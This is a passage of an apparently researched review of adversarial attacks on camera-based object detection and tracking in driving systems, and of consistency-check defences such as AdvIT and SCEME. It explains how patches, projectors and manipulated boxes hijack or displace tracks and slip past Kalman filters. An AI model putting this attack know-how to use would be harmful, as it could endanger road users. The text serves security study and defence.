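# Detecting adversarial attacks on video object detection and tracking by checking consistency across frames

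## How software detects and tracks objects in video, and what an attacker can change

Self-driving cars, drones, robots and surveillance systems use cameras to detect what is around them. Software finds the objects in each video frame, gives each one a class such as "car" or "person", and links the results across frames to track each object's path. Other software uses those classes and paths to decide whether to brake, steer or raise an alarm. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the scene (such as a patterned patch on the back of a car), the camera or the image data that makes the output wrong in a way that serves the attacker.

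Many defences search the image for signs of tampering, so they tend to work only against the kinds of tampering their designers had in mind. Other defences work mainly on the output, testing its spatio-temporal consistency, meaning whether an object's class, position and movement fit together over several frames. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, gives a simple example. A pedestrian's outline in the image is narrow and upright, and a pedestrian typically moves more slowly than a car, so if the output contains a "person" with the outline and speed of a car, something is wrong. The program that runs such a test and raises the alarm is called an attack detector. It runs after the object detector and the tracker and uses their output.

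### The object detector

An object detector is a neural network that takes a single frame and outputs a list of candidate objects. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, write each candidate as

$$h_i = (b_i, c_i, \mathbf{p}_i)$$

The bounding box $b_i$ is an upright rectangle around the object, stored as a position, a width and a height. The confidence $c_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ holds one probability for each class that the network can output.

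YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, predicts boxes, confidence scores and class probabilities in one pass over the image. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the network as working on a grid in which each cell predicts several boxes with their confidence scores but only one set of class probabilities. A box's final score is the product of the probability of the class given that an object is there, the probability that an object is there, and how well the predicted box fits the true one. An attacker can separately lower the confidence to hide an object, shift the class probabilities to change its label, or alter the box coordinates to change its detected position.

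An object detector of this kind processes each frame without using information from earlier frames, so nothing in it prevents it from labeling a car as a person for a tenth of a second.

To compare two boxes, the software uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The same horizontal error in pixels lowers the IoU far more for a narrow object than for a wide one. If a car's box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and a second box of the same size is 20 pixels further right, the two share 80 × 60 = 4,800 square pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200. The IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67. If a pedestrian's box, 30 pixels wide and 60 high, is shifted by the same 20 pixels, the shared area is 600 out of 3,000, an IoU of only 0.2.

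The software uses IoU to remove duplicate boxes and to track objects. An object detector usually puts several boxes on one object, so when boxes overlap by more than a threshold, the software keeps the one with the highest confidence score and drops the others.

### From boxes to tracks

A track is the sequence of bounding boxes that the tracking software assigns to one object over time. The dominant way to build tracks is tracking by detection, which runs the object detector on every frame and then links the boxes across frames. The standard minimal version is SORT, which Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) designed to be as simple as possible in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. It uses only the position and size of the boxes, not what the objects look like. In *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026) still used SORT as the baseline on which they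 tested newer additions. SORT processes each new frame in five steps.

1. **Predict.** For every existing track, a Kalman filter (explained below) estimates where the box should be now, on the assumption that the object has kept its velocity.
2. **Match.** The tracker computes the IoU between every predicted box and every new box. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing up two lists at the lowest total cost, then finds the best overall pairing. The tracker throws out any pair whose overlap falls below a set minimum.
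3. **Update.** Each matched box corrects the position, size and velocity of its track. A track without a match simply moves on to its predicted position.
4. **Create.** A new box that fits no track starts a tentative one, with velocity zero. The tentative track has to collect matches over a probation period before it counts as an object.
5. **Delete.** The tracker counts the frames for which a track has gone without a match and deletes the track when the count reaches a limit. In the pseudocode that the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives for SORT, a single match sets this count back to zero.

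The thresholds for creating and deleting tracks vary widely. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track after one missed frame, partly because objects often don't move at the constant velocity their tracker assumed. Driving systems use longer thresholds. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which presented the first attack on multiple object tracking, used a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds of matches to create a track and 2 seconds of misses to delete one, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. Yang and colleagues got slightly better accuracy by confirming tracks after two frames instead of three, and gained little from keeping lost tracks for longer than about a second. These thresholds are meant to help trackers tolerate an object detector's ordinary mistakes. They also help against some attacks, but tracking alone is not a defence, because an attacker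 can exploit the same rules.

SORT measures all motion in image coordinates, so a parked car moves across the picture as the camera passes it, while a car ahead travelling at the camera's speed hardly moves. Many later trackers estimate the camera's motion and subtract it, which improved accuracy on all three datasets that Yang and colleagues used. Others compare appearance as well as position, and both changes leave the basic loop the same.

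Some newer driving systems have no such loop to inspect. In these end-to-end systems, one model turns sensor data into driving decisions. *AD²* (2026) points out that these systems don't provide the bounding boxes and class scores that some defences need.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a measurement, and weights each by how uncertain it is. For an object on a straight line, with estimated position $x$ and velocity $v$, the prediction after a time step $\Delta t$ is

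$$x_k^- = x_{k-1} + v_{k-1}\,\Delta t$$

and the predicted velocity is simply the old one. Then a measurement $z_k$ arrives, which in a tracker is the position of the matched box. The innovation is the measured position minus the predicted one:

$$\nu_k = z_k - x_k^-$$

The update moves both estimates by a fraction of the innovation:

$$x_k = x_k^- + K\nu_k, \qquad v_k = v_{k-1} + K_v\nu_k$$

The gain $K$ equals $P/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the variance of the predicted position and $R$ is the variance of the measurement noise. If the measurements are noisy, $R$ is large, $K$ is small, and the filter stays close to its prediction. The velocity has its own gain $K_v$ because the filter has to estimate velocity from the measured positions.

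*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts at position 0 with a speed of about 4 metres per second and has its position measured every half second. The filter first predicts position 2.0. The measurement is 1.8, so the innovation (the measurement minus the prediction) is −0.2. With a gain of 0.969, the updated position is 1.806, and the velocity estimate drops to 3.923. At the next step, the prediction is 3.768 and the measurement is 4.3, so the innovation is 0.532 and the velocity estimate rises to 4.655.

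One measurement half a metre off the prediction changed the estimated speed by almost a fifth, and every later prediction starts from the new speed. An attacker who can displace a box for a frame or two therefore changes where the tracker searches next. An unusually large innovation is a warning sign, and several hand-written attack detectors test for it.

### Four things an attacker may want

A misclassification attack changes the class that the detector assigns to an object. Certain stickers on a stop sign can make the detector label it a speed limit sign, so the car drives on. Man and colleagues focus on the case where the detector labels the car ahead a "person", which could make the vehicle behind it brake hard on a motorway.

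Creation makes the software detect an object that does not exist, such as a pedestrian who is only an image projected onto the road. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) gives an unnecessary stop as the likely result. Removal hides a real object, so that when a pedestrian steps out, for example, no box appears and the car does not slow down.

Tracker hijacking, introduced by Jia and colleagues, moves a track (which they call a "tracker") away from its object. Their patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car's true box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The new box overlaps the predicted position enough that the tracking software matches it to the old track, giving the track a false sideways velocity. In one of their two examples, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the vehicle behind runs into it. In the other, a parked car seems to pull out into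 the road, and an approaching vehicle makes an emergency stop.

The evidence available to a consistency check depends on which of these goals the attacker pursues. Misclassification makes the object's class wrong but leaves its motion roughly correct, so the two can contradict each other. Hijacking falsifies the motion of a correctly classified object, but the false motion may look ordinary, as in Muller and colleagues' example of a car that appears to change lanes. To pass the check, a created object needs both a plausible class and a plausible path. Removing an object leaves only a gap where its track used to be, or no evidence if the object never had a track.

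### How the attacker gets in, and what the attacker knows

A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera or the way the camera records it. Attackers can use printed patches, a television screen on the back of a car, or a projector, and they can also target the sensor itself. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* used a low-cost projector to send patterns into three cameras, exploiting lens flare and automatic exposure to create false objects or alter real ones. Success rates reached 100% at some distances.

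A digital attack edits the image data after the camera has recorded it. Wu and colleagues, for example, make small changes to pixel values across the whole image, computed either separately for each frame or once for all frames. Man and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model, arguing that anyone able to rewrite the images could probably rewrite the system's decisions too. Muller and colleagues do test against them, because a digital attacker is not limited by lighting, distance or printing, so the results give a lower bound on how well the defence performs.

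"Digital" can also describe how an attack is tested, even when the attack is meant to be physical. Researchers often compute a patch that could be printed or displayed, then insert it into recorded video instead of testing it on the road. Most of the figures from Man and colleagues come from tests like this; their trials with real screens and projectors covered 45 attacks.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a great deal. A pipeline-aware attacker knows the object detector and tracker in full, including the trained weights, but does not take the defence into account. A defence-aware attacker also knows the attack detector and tries to avoid triggering it. Both use optimisation to search for a patch that produces the wrong class, but the defence-aware attacker's patch must also produce a sequence of boxes that passes the attack detector's check. Researchers often call these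 attackers "non-adaptive" and "adaptive".

Real attackers may know less than either. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of shore cameras and disguised drone boats, distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the object detector's weights, a gray-box attacker knows only the model family, and a black-box attacker develops the patch on one architecture and faces another. The patches hid boats less often when the attacker had less access.

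### Measuring a defence

The detection rate is the share of attacked cases that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that trigger one. A stricter threshold usually raises both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. For example, if one tracked object in 10,000 is under attack, an attack detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it catches.

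For misclassification, Man and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all attacked objects that end up with the wrong class and raise no alarm:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{misclassification rate} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

The detection rate here covers only objects whose class the attack changed. When defence-aware attackers used patches of 60 × 60 pixels in images of 416 × 416, the misclassification rate was 87.6% and the detection rate was 85.67%. The attack's success rate was therefore 0.876 × (1 − 0.8567), or 12.55%. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the misclassification rate was 73.25%, the detection rate 98.74% and the success rate 0.92%. Both rates need reporting because a low success rate can come from a weak attack as well as from a good defence.

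Other papers define "success" differently. Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful once the tracker no longer matches the object to its original track. Reifschneider's "evasion success rate" is the share of attacks that hide a boat from the camera, before any consistency check runs. Comparing percentages from different papers therefore requires checking what each one counts.

Attack detectors come in two broad types. In a model-based check, people write the test from physics, geometry or explicit rules, and set its thresholds by hand or from measured noise. A simple example is a limit on how fast a fishing boat can plausibly travel. In a learned check, the definition of normal behaviour comes from recorded data. For example, Man and colleagues train a neural network to predict an object's class from its sequence of boxes alone, and raise an alarm when the prediction differs from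 the object detector's class. They call their approach "data-driven" and contrast it with "model-based" methods that need detailed physical models. Reifschneider, however, uses "model-based" for scoring methods fitted to recorded boat traffic, which this report calls learned checks.

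## What tracking stops by itself, and attacks on the tracker

By the late 2010s, researchers had fooled object detectors with stickers on stop signs and patches on cars, and they usually measured success frame by frame. But a driving system acts on tracks, and the thresholds for creating and deleting tracks filter out brief errors. So there was good reason to expect tracking to stop most of these attacks from affecting the driving.

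Jia and colleagues quantified this in May 2019. At the recommended setting, the tracker deletes an object's track after 60 missed frames, so an attacker who only hides the object from the detector has to succeed in about 60 frames in a row. They expressed this as a success rate of over 98%, because an attack that fails once in 60 frames (a success rate of 59/60, or 98.3%) still isn't good enough. A recent road test they cited had reached 72%.

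The 98% is only a rough guide. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would succeed in every frame of a given 60-frame run 36% of the time, and one with a 72% rate almost never would. Real frames aren't independent, since a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so long runs are more likely than this suggests. The 98% also covers only removal. Creating a false object takes 6 successful frames in a row at the same setting, which an attack with a 72% success rate would achieve 14% of the time if frames were independent. A tracker such as SORT also doesn't correct a wrong class.

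### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues' own attack, tracker hijacking, needs far fewer frames. With it, an attacker who knows the pipeline makes a parked car seem to pull out, or the car ahead seem to leave its lane.

For the test, Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a large collection of driving videos, and picked ten that suited each goal. They attacked a system that combined the object detector YOLOv3 with a Kalman filter and IoU matching.

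Attacking two to three consecutive frames was enough on average, whatever the thresholds for creating and deleting tracks. Attacking a single frame worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's setting for measurement noise, and attacking three worked nearly every time. Hiding the object for fewer than 60 frames worked at most about 25% of the time. It succeeded when the car carrying the camera changed direction while the object was hidden, so that the object reappeared outside the tracker's search area.

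These rates apply only when the attacker has already fooled the object detector in the relevant frames. They show how weak the tracker is, but not how often a real patch would produce the false boxes.

### Why the error outlasts the attack

The Kalman filter corrects its position and velocity estimates in proportion to the innovation. Suppose a car's box is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the picture, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. Suppose also that the position gain is 0.8 and the velocity gain is 0.3 per frame. The attacker replaces the true box with one 50 pixels to the right. Its IoU with the prediction is 50/150, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The estimated position moves by 0.8 × 50 = 40 pixels, and the estimated velocity rises from zero to 0.3 × 50 = 15 pixels per frame.

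In the next frame the attack is over and the detector returns the true box, but the tracker now predicts a box 40 + 15 = 55 pixels to the right of it. The IoU of the two boxes is 45/155, or 0.29, so the match fails. Without a match, there is no innovation to correct the false velocity. The track keeps moving 15 pixels per frame until the tracker deletes it, two seconds later at the recommended setting. The true box belongs to no track and must be matched for 0.2 seconds before the car counts as an object again.

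If the false box had been only 30 pixels off, the next prediction would have been 33 pixels off and its IoU with the true box 0.50. The true box would then have matched and pulled the track back, so one manipulated frame often isn't enough. A second one starts from a track that is already displaced and moving.

A parked car that seems to pull out leaves a false obstacle on the road for up to two seconds, which is long enough for an emergency stop. When the car ahead seems to leave the lane, the danger lies in the short gap of 0.2 seconds before its new track exists. Jia and colleagues didn't test whether a vehicle would crash.

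### From recorded video to the road

In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022), Muller, Man and colleagues hijacked trackers using real cameras and vehicles. They attacked Siamese trackers, which follow one chosen object by searching each new frame for the area that looks most like it. The attacker projects light patterns onto nearby surfaces to draw the tracker's box away from the object. The aim is to cause a collision or a needless stop, or to get an intruder past a security camera. The attacker has to know where the camera is and film roughly the same view, but can prepare the patterns on a different Siamese tracker from the target. The same group later built VOGUES, a defence against hijacking.

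The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases on recorded video and 91.1% in simulation. In real scenes the rate was 89% when the attacker had prepared the patterns in advance and 80.8% when a laptop computed them on the spot. The real-scene figures come from few trials, with at most nine prepared attacks and eleven live ones for each tracker used to generate the patterns. Half of the prepared attacks that failed did so because other light, such as a car's tail lights, washed out the projection. Most attacks took between 10 and 100 frames, or roughly 0.3 to 3 seconds.

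Muller and colleagues also broke the displacement into small steps, so that a Kalman filter applied to the tracker's output wouldn't correct it. An earlier digital attack on Siamese trackers had made the box move unrealistically around the picture, which such a filter can easily prevent. The gradual displacement is the more worrying result for consistency checks, because a test for sudden jumps may miss a change spread over a second or two.

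Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ControlLoc* that the projector attack doesn't carry over to trackers that follow many objects at once, as driving systems must. One reason they give is that these trackers require each new box to overlap the predicted one. They also criticise the 2019 evaluation because, they write, Jia and colleagues placed the false boxes by hand instead of making the object detector produce them. When Ma, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 patch method, it worked in 20.69% of digital trials and in none of the physical ones.

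Ma and colleagues' own attack has the same goals as the 2019 one and shows its patch on a screen mounted on the back of a car. The attacker has full knowledge of the object detector but needs to know only the tracker's matching conditions. The average success rate across combinations of four object detectors and four trackers was 98.1% in digital tests, and with a real car it was 79%. Ma and colleagues then ran the attack in a simulator against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Vehicles collided in 72.5% of the trials meant to cause a collision and made emergency stops in 96.3% of those meant to cause a stop. The 2019 paper was right about the weakness in the tracker, but no one showed a patch that exploits it reliably in the physical world until 2025.

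### More sensors, and a repair for the filter

Adding sensors may not force an attacker to deceive all of them in the same way. Apollo combines cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. In *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found from its code that Apollo relies mainly on the LiDAR. If a track matches a camera box but no LiDAR box, Apollo still counts the object as missed.

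An attacker who wants to displace a track therefore needs to shift and hide only the LiDAR boxes. Pan and colleagues tested this in a simulator on a car driving straight ahead beside the Apollo vehicle. Apollo's tracker estimated that the car was moving sideways towards the Apollo vehicle, which braked hard. The attacker knows the object detector but, unlike the 2019 attacker, doesn't need to read the tracker's internal state. The team changed the detected boxes directly and didn't try to deceive a real LiDAR.

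Pan and colleagues blame the Kalman filter. In the standard filter, the correction grows in proportion to the innovation (the gap between measurement and prediction), without any upper limit. The gain doesn't depend on the innovation, so their description of the filter as relying more on measurements further from the prediction is imprecise. The filter is designed for Gaussian noise, for which very large innovations almost never occur, so it has no rule for a large one chosen by an attacker.

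Their repair adds the missing limit. Before the update, it replaces the innovation $\nu$ with

$$\phi(\nu) = \begin{cases} \nu & \text{if } |\nu| \le \nu_{\max} \\ \operatorname{sgn}(\nu)\,\nu_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limit $\nu_{\max}$ is the 95th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent innovations, with a separate limit for each direction. According to their mathematical analysis, this slows the error's growth by the ratio of the limit to the size of the attacker's shift. They tested it on 21 recorded drives from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, with two trackers that use LiDAR boxes and two that use camera boxes.

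| Tracker | Largest error without repair | Largest error with repair | Average error without repair | Average error with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, LiDAR | 4.53 m | 0.30 m | 0.79 m | 0.05 m |
| AB3DMOT, LiDAR | 1.71 m | 0.58 m | 0.27 m | 0.09 m |
| Apollo, camera | 126 pixels | 91 pixels | 37.20 pixels | 27.05 pixels |
| Jia and colleagues' tracker, camera | 413 pixels | 196 pixels | 30.85 pixels | 25.69 pixels |

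On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to make the car ahead seem to be off the road. With the repair, both LiDAR trackers' errors stayed below that. The camera trackers improved much less, and an error of 196 pixels is still very large.

The limit also needs careful tuning. With the limit set at the 99th percentile, AB3DMOT's largest error rose to 1.27 metres, back above the dangerous level. At the 90th, its tracking accuracy on a standard measure fell from 0.854 to 0.554. The record of recent innovations needs protecting too, because the attack adds to it. When Pan and colleagues left out the step that discards outliers, Apollo's largest error reached 55.6 metres, far worse than with no repair.

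Clipping limits the damage from an attack but doesn't detect it. It also does nothing about shifts smaller than the limit, and an attacker can aim for those. *Stochastic MPC Based Attacks on Object Tracking in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sinha and Farhood, 2023) describes an attack that keeps the innovations as small as possible while still pushing the estimate where the attacker wants it. The attacker knows the filter's noise settings but can't read the victim's sensors, so it has to estimate the scene with similar sensors of its own. In simulation, the attack misled an adaptive cruise control into dangerous situations, including collisions. Sinha and Farhood don't specify how an attacker would alter the sensor readings in practice. Pan and colleagues didn't test their repair against an attacker like this.

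### Object detectors that see several frames

Another idea is to have the object detector itself use earlier images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this protects a network that takes four images, half a second apart in its standard design, and finds the objects in the last one. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and tried to make it miss objects, using a single pattern that had to work on every scene. The pattern was either a patch covering about 1% of the image or faint noise over the whole image.

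The earlier images gave little protection. On KITTI, the average precision for cars, a score that combines missed and false detections, fell from 74.82% to 13.62% with the patch and to 2.08% with the stronger of two noise levels. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, it fell from 73.20% to 6.20% and 0.15%. Changing only the last image had a much weaker effect than changing all four, so the network does use the earlier images. But the attacker put the same kind of disturbance into all four, and the network wasn't trained to look for contradictions between them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also concluded that a longer history makes the network more robust, though their figures for different lengths are for clean images.

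Training on attacked images helped more. A network trained on patches scored 52.18% on KITTI under a new patch, but the training lowered its score on clean images from 74.82% to 66.47%. But the protection was often specific to the kind of attack. On nuScenes, a network trained against noise scored 71.85% under noise of the same strength and only 3.51% under a patch. In a trial on a single sequence, noise made for those images still hid every object from a network trained this way.

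### Trackers in 2026

Newer trackers still depend on the object detector. Wu and colleagues tested SORT and three successors, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT, in a driving simulator. Their attacker knows the object detector and floods the picture with false boxes to disrupt tracking in general rather than target one object. HOTA is a score that combines how well a system finds objects with how consistently it keeps their identities. With YOLOv3 as the object detector, the attack lowered HOTA from 53–56% to 15–17%. With the newer YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%.

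All four trackers were within about two points of each other with the same object detector, so comparing appearance, as Deep SORT and Strong SORT do, made little difference. This is consistent with the 60-frame analysis because the attack changed 300 consecutive frames. The trackers were largely unaffected in the first few frames, while false boxes were still rare. Using the same pattern on every frame did less harm, and most of the false objects it produced were birds or chairs, which driving software often ignores.

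Some recent attacks don't need to alter the picture. *Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a tracking camera. The picture then moves in a way the tracker doesn't predict, and the track can jump to a nearby object. Comparing appearance doesn't reliably prevent this, because trackers that do so still search mainly near the object's last position. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), the attacker makes the tracker confuse one object's identity with another's just by moving in a particular way. Every box can then be correct, and the only error is assigning boxes to the wrong tracks.

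## The first checks: comparing neighbouring frames and surrounding objects

In 2019, the year Jia and colleagues hijacked a tracker, other researchers began to use agreement between frames as a defence. A similar check had already worked on still images. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Its check runs the network on two randomly chosen, overlapping pieces of the picture and compares the classes where they overlap. The two results mostly agree on clean pictures but often disagree on attacked ones, because the attacker computed the noise for the whole picture and it loses much of its effect when the network sees only a piece.

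The check reached an area under the curve (AUC) of nearly 1, even against attackers who knew about it. The AUC is the probability that an attack detector gives a random attacked case a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC covers all possible thresholds, an attack detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold someone needs.

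### Rebuilding a frame from its neighbours

In video, an earlier frame can provide the second view of the scene. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses earlier frames in this way to check for attacks.

1. A neural network compares an earlier frame with the current one and estimates the optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each pixel has moved.
2. The program moves the pixels of the earlier frame along this flow, to which it can add some random noise. The result, a "pseudo frame", should look much like the current frame, although all its pixels come from the earlier one.
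3. The object detector runs on both the real frame and the rebuilt one.
4. If the two outputs differ too much, the program raises an alarm.

To compare the outputs, the program matches each box in the rebuilt frame with the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, then averages the overlaps, measured as intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the rebuilt frame contains three cars and the attacker has hidden one of them in the real frame. The overlaps might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0, for an average of 0.57, compared with about 0.85 for a clean frame.

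This measure ignores class labels, so the score doesn't change if an attack relabels a car as a "person" without moving its box. An extra box in the real frame doesn't lower the score either, because the score is averaged over the boxes in the rebuilt frame. AdvIT's good results on object detection must therefore come from attacks that moved or removed boxes.

Xiao and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.97 and 1 for detecting two versions of an attack on an object detector, using one, three or five earlier frames, even when the attacker had also added separate noise to each earlier frame. Stronger noise was harder to detect. At the highest strength they tried, the AUC fell to 0.835 with one earlier frame and 0.952 with five. They report a detection rate above 95% across several vision tasks. The check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame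 every 0.033 seconds, so only the fastest versions could check every frame.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and looks for noise that produces the wrong output on both the real frame and the rebuilt ones. The detection rate stayed almost the same. But in their formula for this attack, the attacker changes only the current frame, while the pixels of the rebuilt frame come from earlier ones. The attacker can therefore influence the rebuilt frame only by distorting the flow estimate, and is much weaker than someone who can put a patch in front of the camera.

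Man and colleagues argue that a patch can escape AdvIT. A patch on the back of a car moves with the car, so the optical flow carries it to the right place in the rebuilt frame. If it fools the object detector in both frames, the two outputs agree and AdvIT raises no alarm. They reason from how AdvIT works and give no measurements, but the argument is convincing. Noise computed for a single frame may not still work after a slightly wrong flow estimate shifts it, whereas attackers design patches to work at many positions and sizes.

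AdvIT did much worse when Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, tested it on networks that give a whole clip one label, such as "bowling". For this task, AdvIT compares class probabilities instead of boxes. Its average AUC over four attacks on four networks was 0.552, and in 8 of the 16 cases the AUC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. AdvIT still did well (0.84 to 0.97) against the strongest attack, which made the networks give wrong labels with very high confidence. It did worst against an attack that changes the frames' colours and produces wrong labels with low confidence. Mumcu and Yilmaz were promoting their own attack detector, and their task involves no boxes, so these results don't carry over to object detection. They do suggest that AdvIT's near-perfect scores depended heavily on the choice of attack.

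A simpler approach compares the outputs for neighbouring frames without rebuilding anything. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) used this approach in video classification to find frames whose labels differ from those of the surrounding frames. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, applied a similar idea to removal attacks on driving video. Mu's program compares the object detector's raw output with its output half a second earlier. The average squared difference was 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when one of them contained a patch. The program detected 95% of frames with a large patch and 52% of those with a small one.

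Mu's program also partly handles a patch that stays in view. After an alarm, it masks the suspicious pixels, runs the object detector again, and keeps the new output as the reference for later frames. This works only if the first half second of video is clean and the program detects the patch when it appears. A patch on an approaching car starts out small, and the program misses small patches in about half the frames. It then stores each missed frame as a clean reference. Mu pasted patches into the video along random paths and didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence.

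### Counting only disturbances that last

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, get their second view from the current frame itself. Their program makes a copy of the frame with fewer colour levels and runs the object detector on both versions. The copy looks almost the same to a person, and if the frame is clean, the detector should find nearly the same objects in both. An attacker's noise often depends on exact pixel values, so reducing the colour levels can destroy its effect.

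The difficult part is to express the difference between two lists of boxes as one number. The standard accuracy score for object detectors, mean average precision, gives every box equal weight. Small, distant objects come and go even between a clean frame and its copy, so this score produces many false alarms. Li and Velipasalar instead match boxes that have the same class and overlap enough, and then compute

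$$D = \frac{\alpha_m D_m + \alpha_e D_e + \alpha_l D_l}{\alpha_m + \alpha_e + \alpha_l}$$

$D_m$ measures how much matched boxes differ in area and confidence, $D_e$ covers extra boxes found only in the copy, $D_l$ covers boxes lost from the copy, and the $\alpha$ values are weights. Because the terms depend on area, a large car that disappears counts for much more than a distant pedestrian who does. Unlike AdvIT's measure, this one also captures class changes, since a "car" and a "person" in the same place don't match and count as one lost box and one extra box.

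The second part of the method takes the tracker into account. Li and Velipasalar treat a disturbance as a real attack only if it outlasts the tracker's deletion limit. Their rule raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ in every one of the last $n$ frames:

$$\text{alarm} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[D_i > \theta]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (Li and Velipasalar write the rule with plus and minus signs instead, which taken literally would also raise an alarm when two frames out of three are below the threshold.)

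The reasoning fits removal attacks but not tracker hijacking, for which Jia and colleagues needed only two to three frames on average. Li and Velipasalar knew this and set $n$ to 3 in their experiments, far below the recommended deletion limit of 60 frames. With $n$ at 60, the rule would miss hijacking entirely and would report a hidden object only at about the time the tracker dropped it. Even with $n$ at 3, it misses attacks on one or two frames, some of which succeed.

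They tested the method with the object detector YOLOv3 on two sets of driving video, Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD) and Cityscapes. On single frames, the method's best setting correctly classified 83.77% of BDD cases and 83.88% of Cityscapes cases under a strong attack that uses full knowledge of the network, compared with about 80% on both for the standard score. Against random noise and brightness changes, the new distance was only 62% to 67% accurate.

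| Accuracy under the strong attack | Single frame | Three frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 67.61% | 80.82% |
| Li and Velipasalar's distance | 72.05% | 85.37% |

The single-frame figures in this second comparison are much lower than the 80% and 84% above, although both comparisons used the same colour setting, and Li and Velipasalar don't explain why. Their headline gain of 17.76 points is the difference between the worst and best cells of the table. Most of it comes from waiting for three frames, which adds about 13 points with either score, while the new distance adds between 4 and 5. They didn't run a defence-aware attack.

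### Checking an object against its scene

Within a single frame, the scene around the attacked object also provides evidence. A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a zebra crossing or a street nameplate, so a speed limit sign detected in such a place is suspicious. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, a learned check that uses this kind of scene context.

SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. A second network connects every region to all the others and to the picture as a whole, and passes information between them. It can use four kinds of relationship:

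- other regions on the same object, which should get the same class
- other objects, with their relative position and size
- the background around the object
- the scene as a whole

For each region, SCEME then collects a context profile, a long list of numbers describing the region's appearance and how the network combined it with information from elsewhere in the picture.

The check itself uses autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a much shorter code and then reconstructs the input from that code. It can do this well only for the kind of data on which it trained. Li and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each class, using clean images. When Faster R-CNN labels a region $\hat{c}$, SCEME feeds the region's profile $x$ to the autoencoder $A_{\hat{c}}$ for that class and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is above a threshold:

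$$L(x, A_{\hat{c}}(x)) > \tau$$

If an attacker makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the stop sign's profile goes to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which reconstructs it badly. SCEME also has an autoencoder for the background, so it can catch removal attacks that make the detector classify an object as empty road.

On two standard image collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, the AUC was above 0.95 for most combinations of attack goal and method. Attacks that used faint digital noise to create false objects were the hardest to detect, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.886. For the tests of "physical" attacks, Li and colleagues added stickers to the images by computer.

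Much of this performance came from the object's own region. When Li and colleagues left relationships out of the profile, the AUC for digital misclassification on PASCAL VOC fell from 0.938 to 0.866, but the AUC for digital removal fell only from 0.981 to 0.976. Even the reduced profile contains some scene context, because the network draws on pixels well beyond a region's edges when it processes that region. The relationships mattered most at low false alarm rates. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs, the full profile caught 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the reduced profile caught 33%. At a rate of 5%, they caught 89% and 83%. These false alarm rates are per region, and each picture contains many regions, so the share of clean pictures with at least one false alarm would be higher.

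A check like this also needs something to compare the object with. SCEME generally did better in pictures with many objects, while in sparse ones it had to rely mainly on appearance. It sometimes flagged the wrong object. In one picture, an attack on a horse set off an alarm for the person beside it.

### An attacker who keeps the scene plausible

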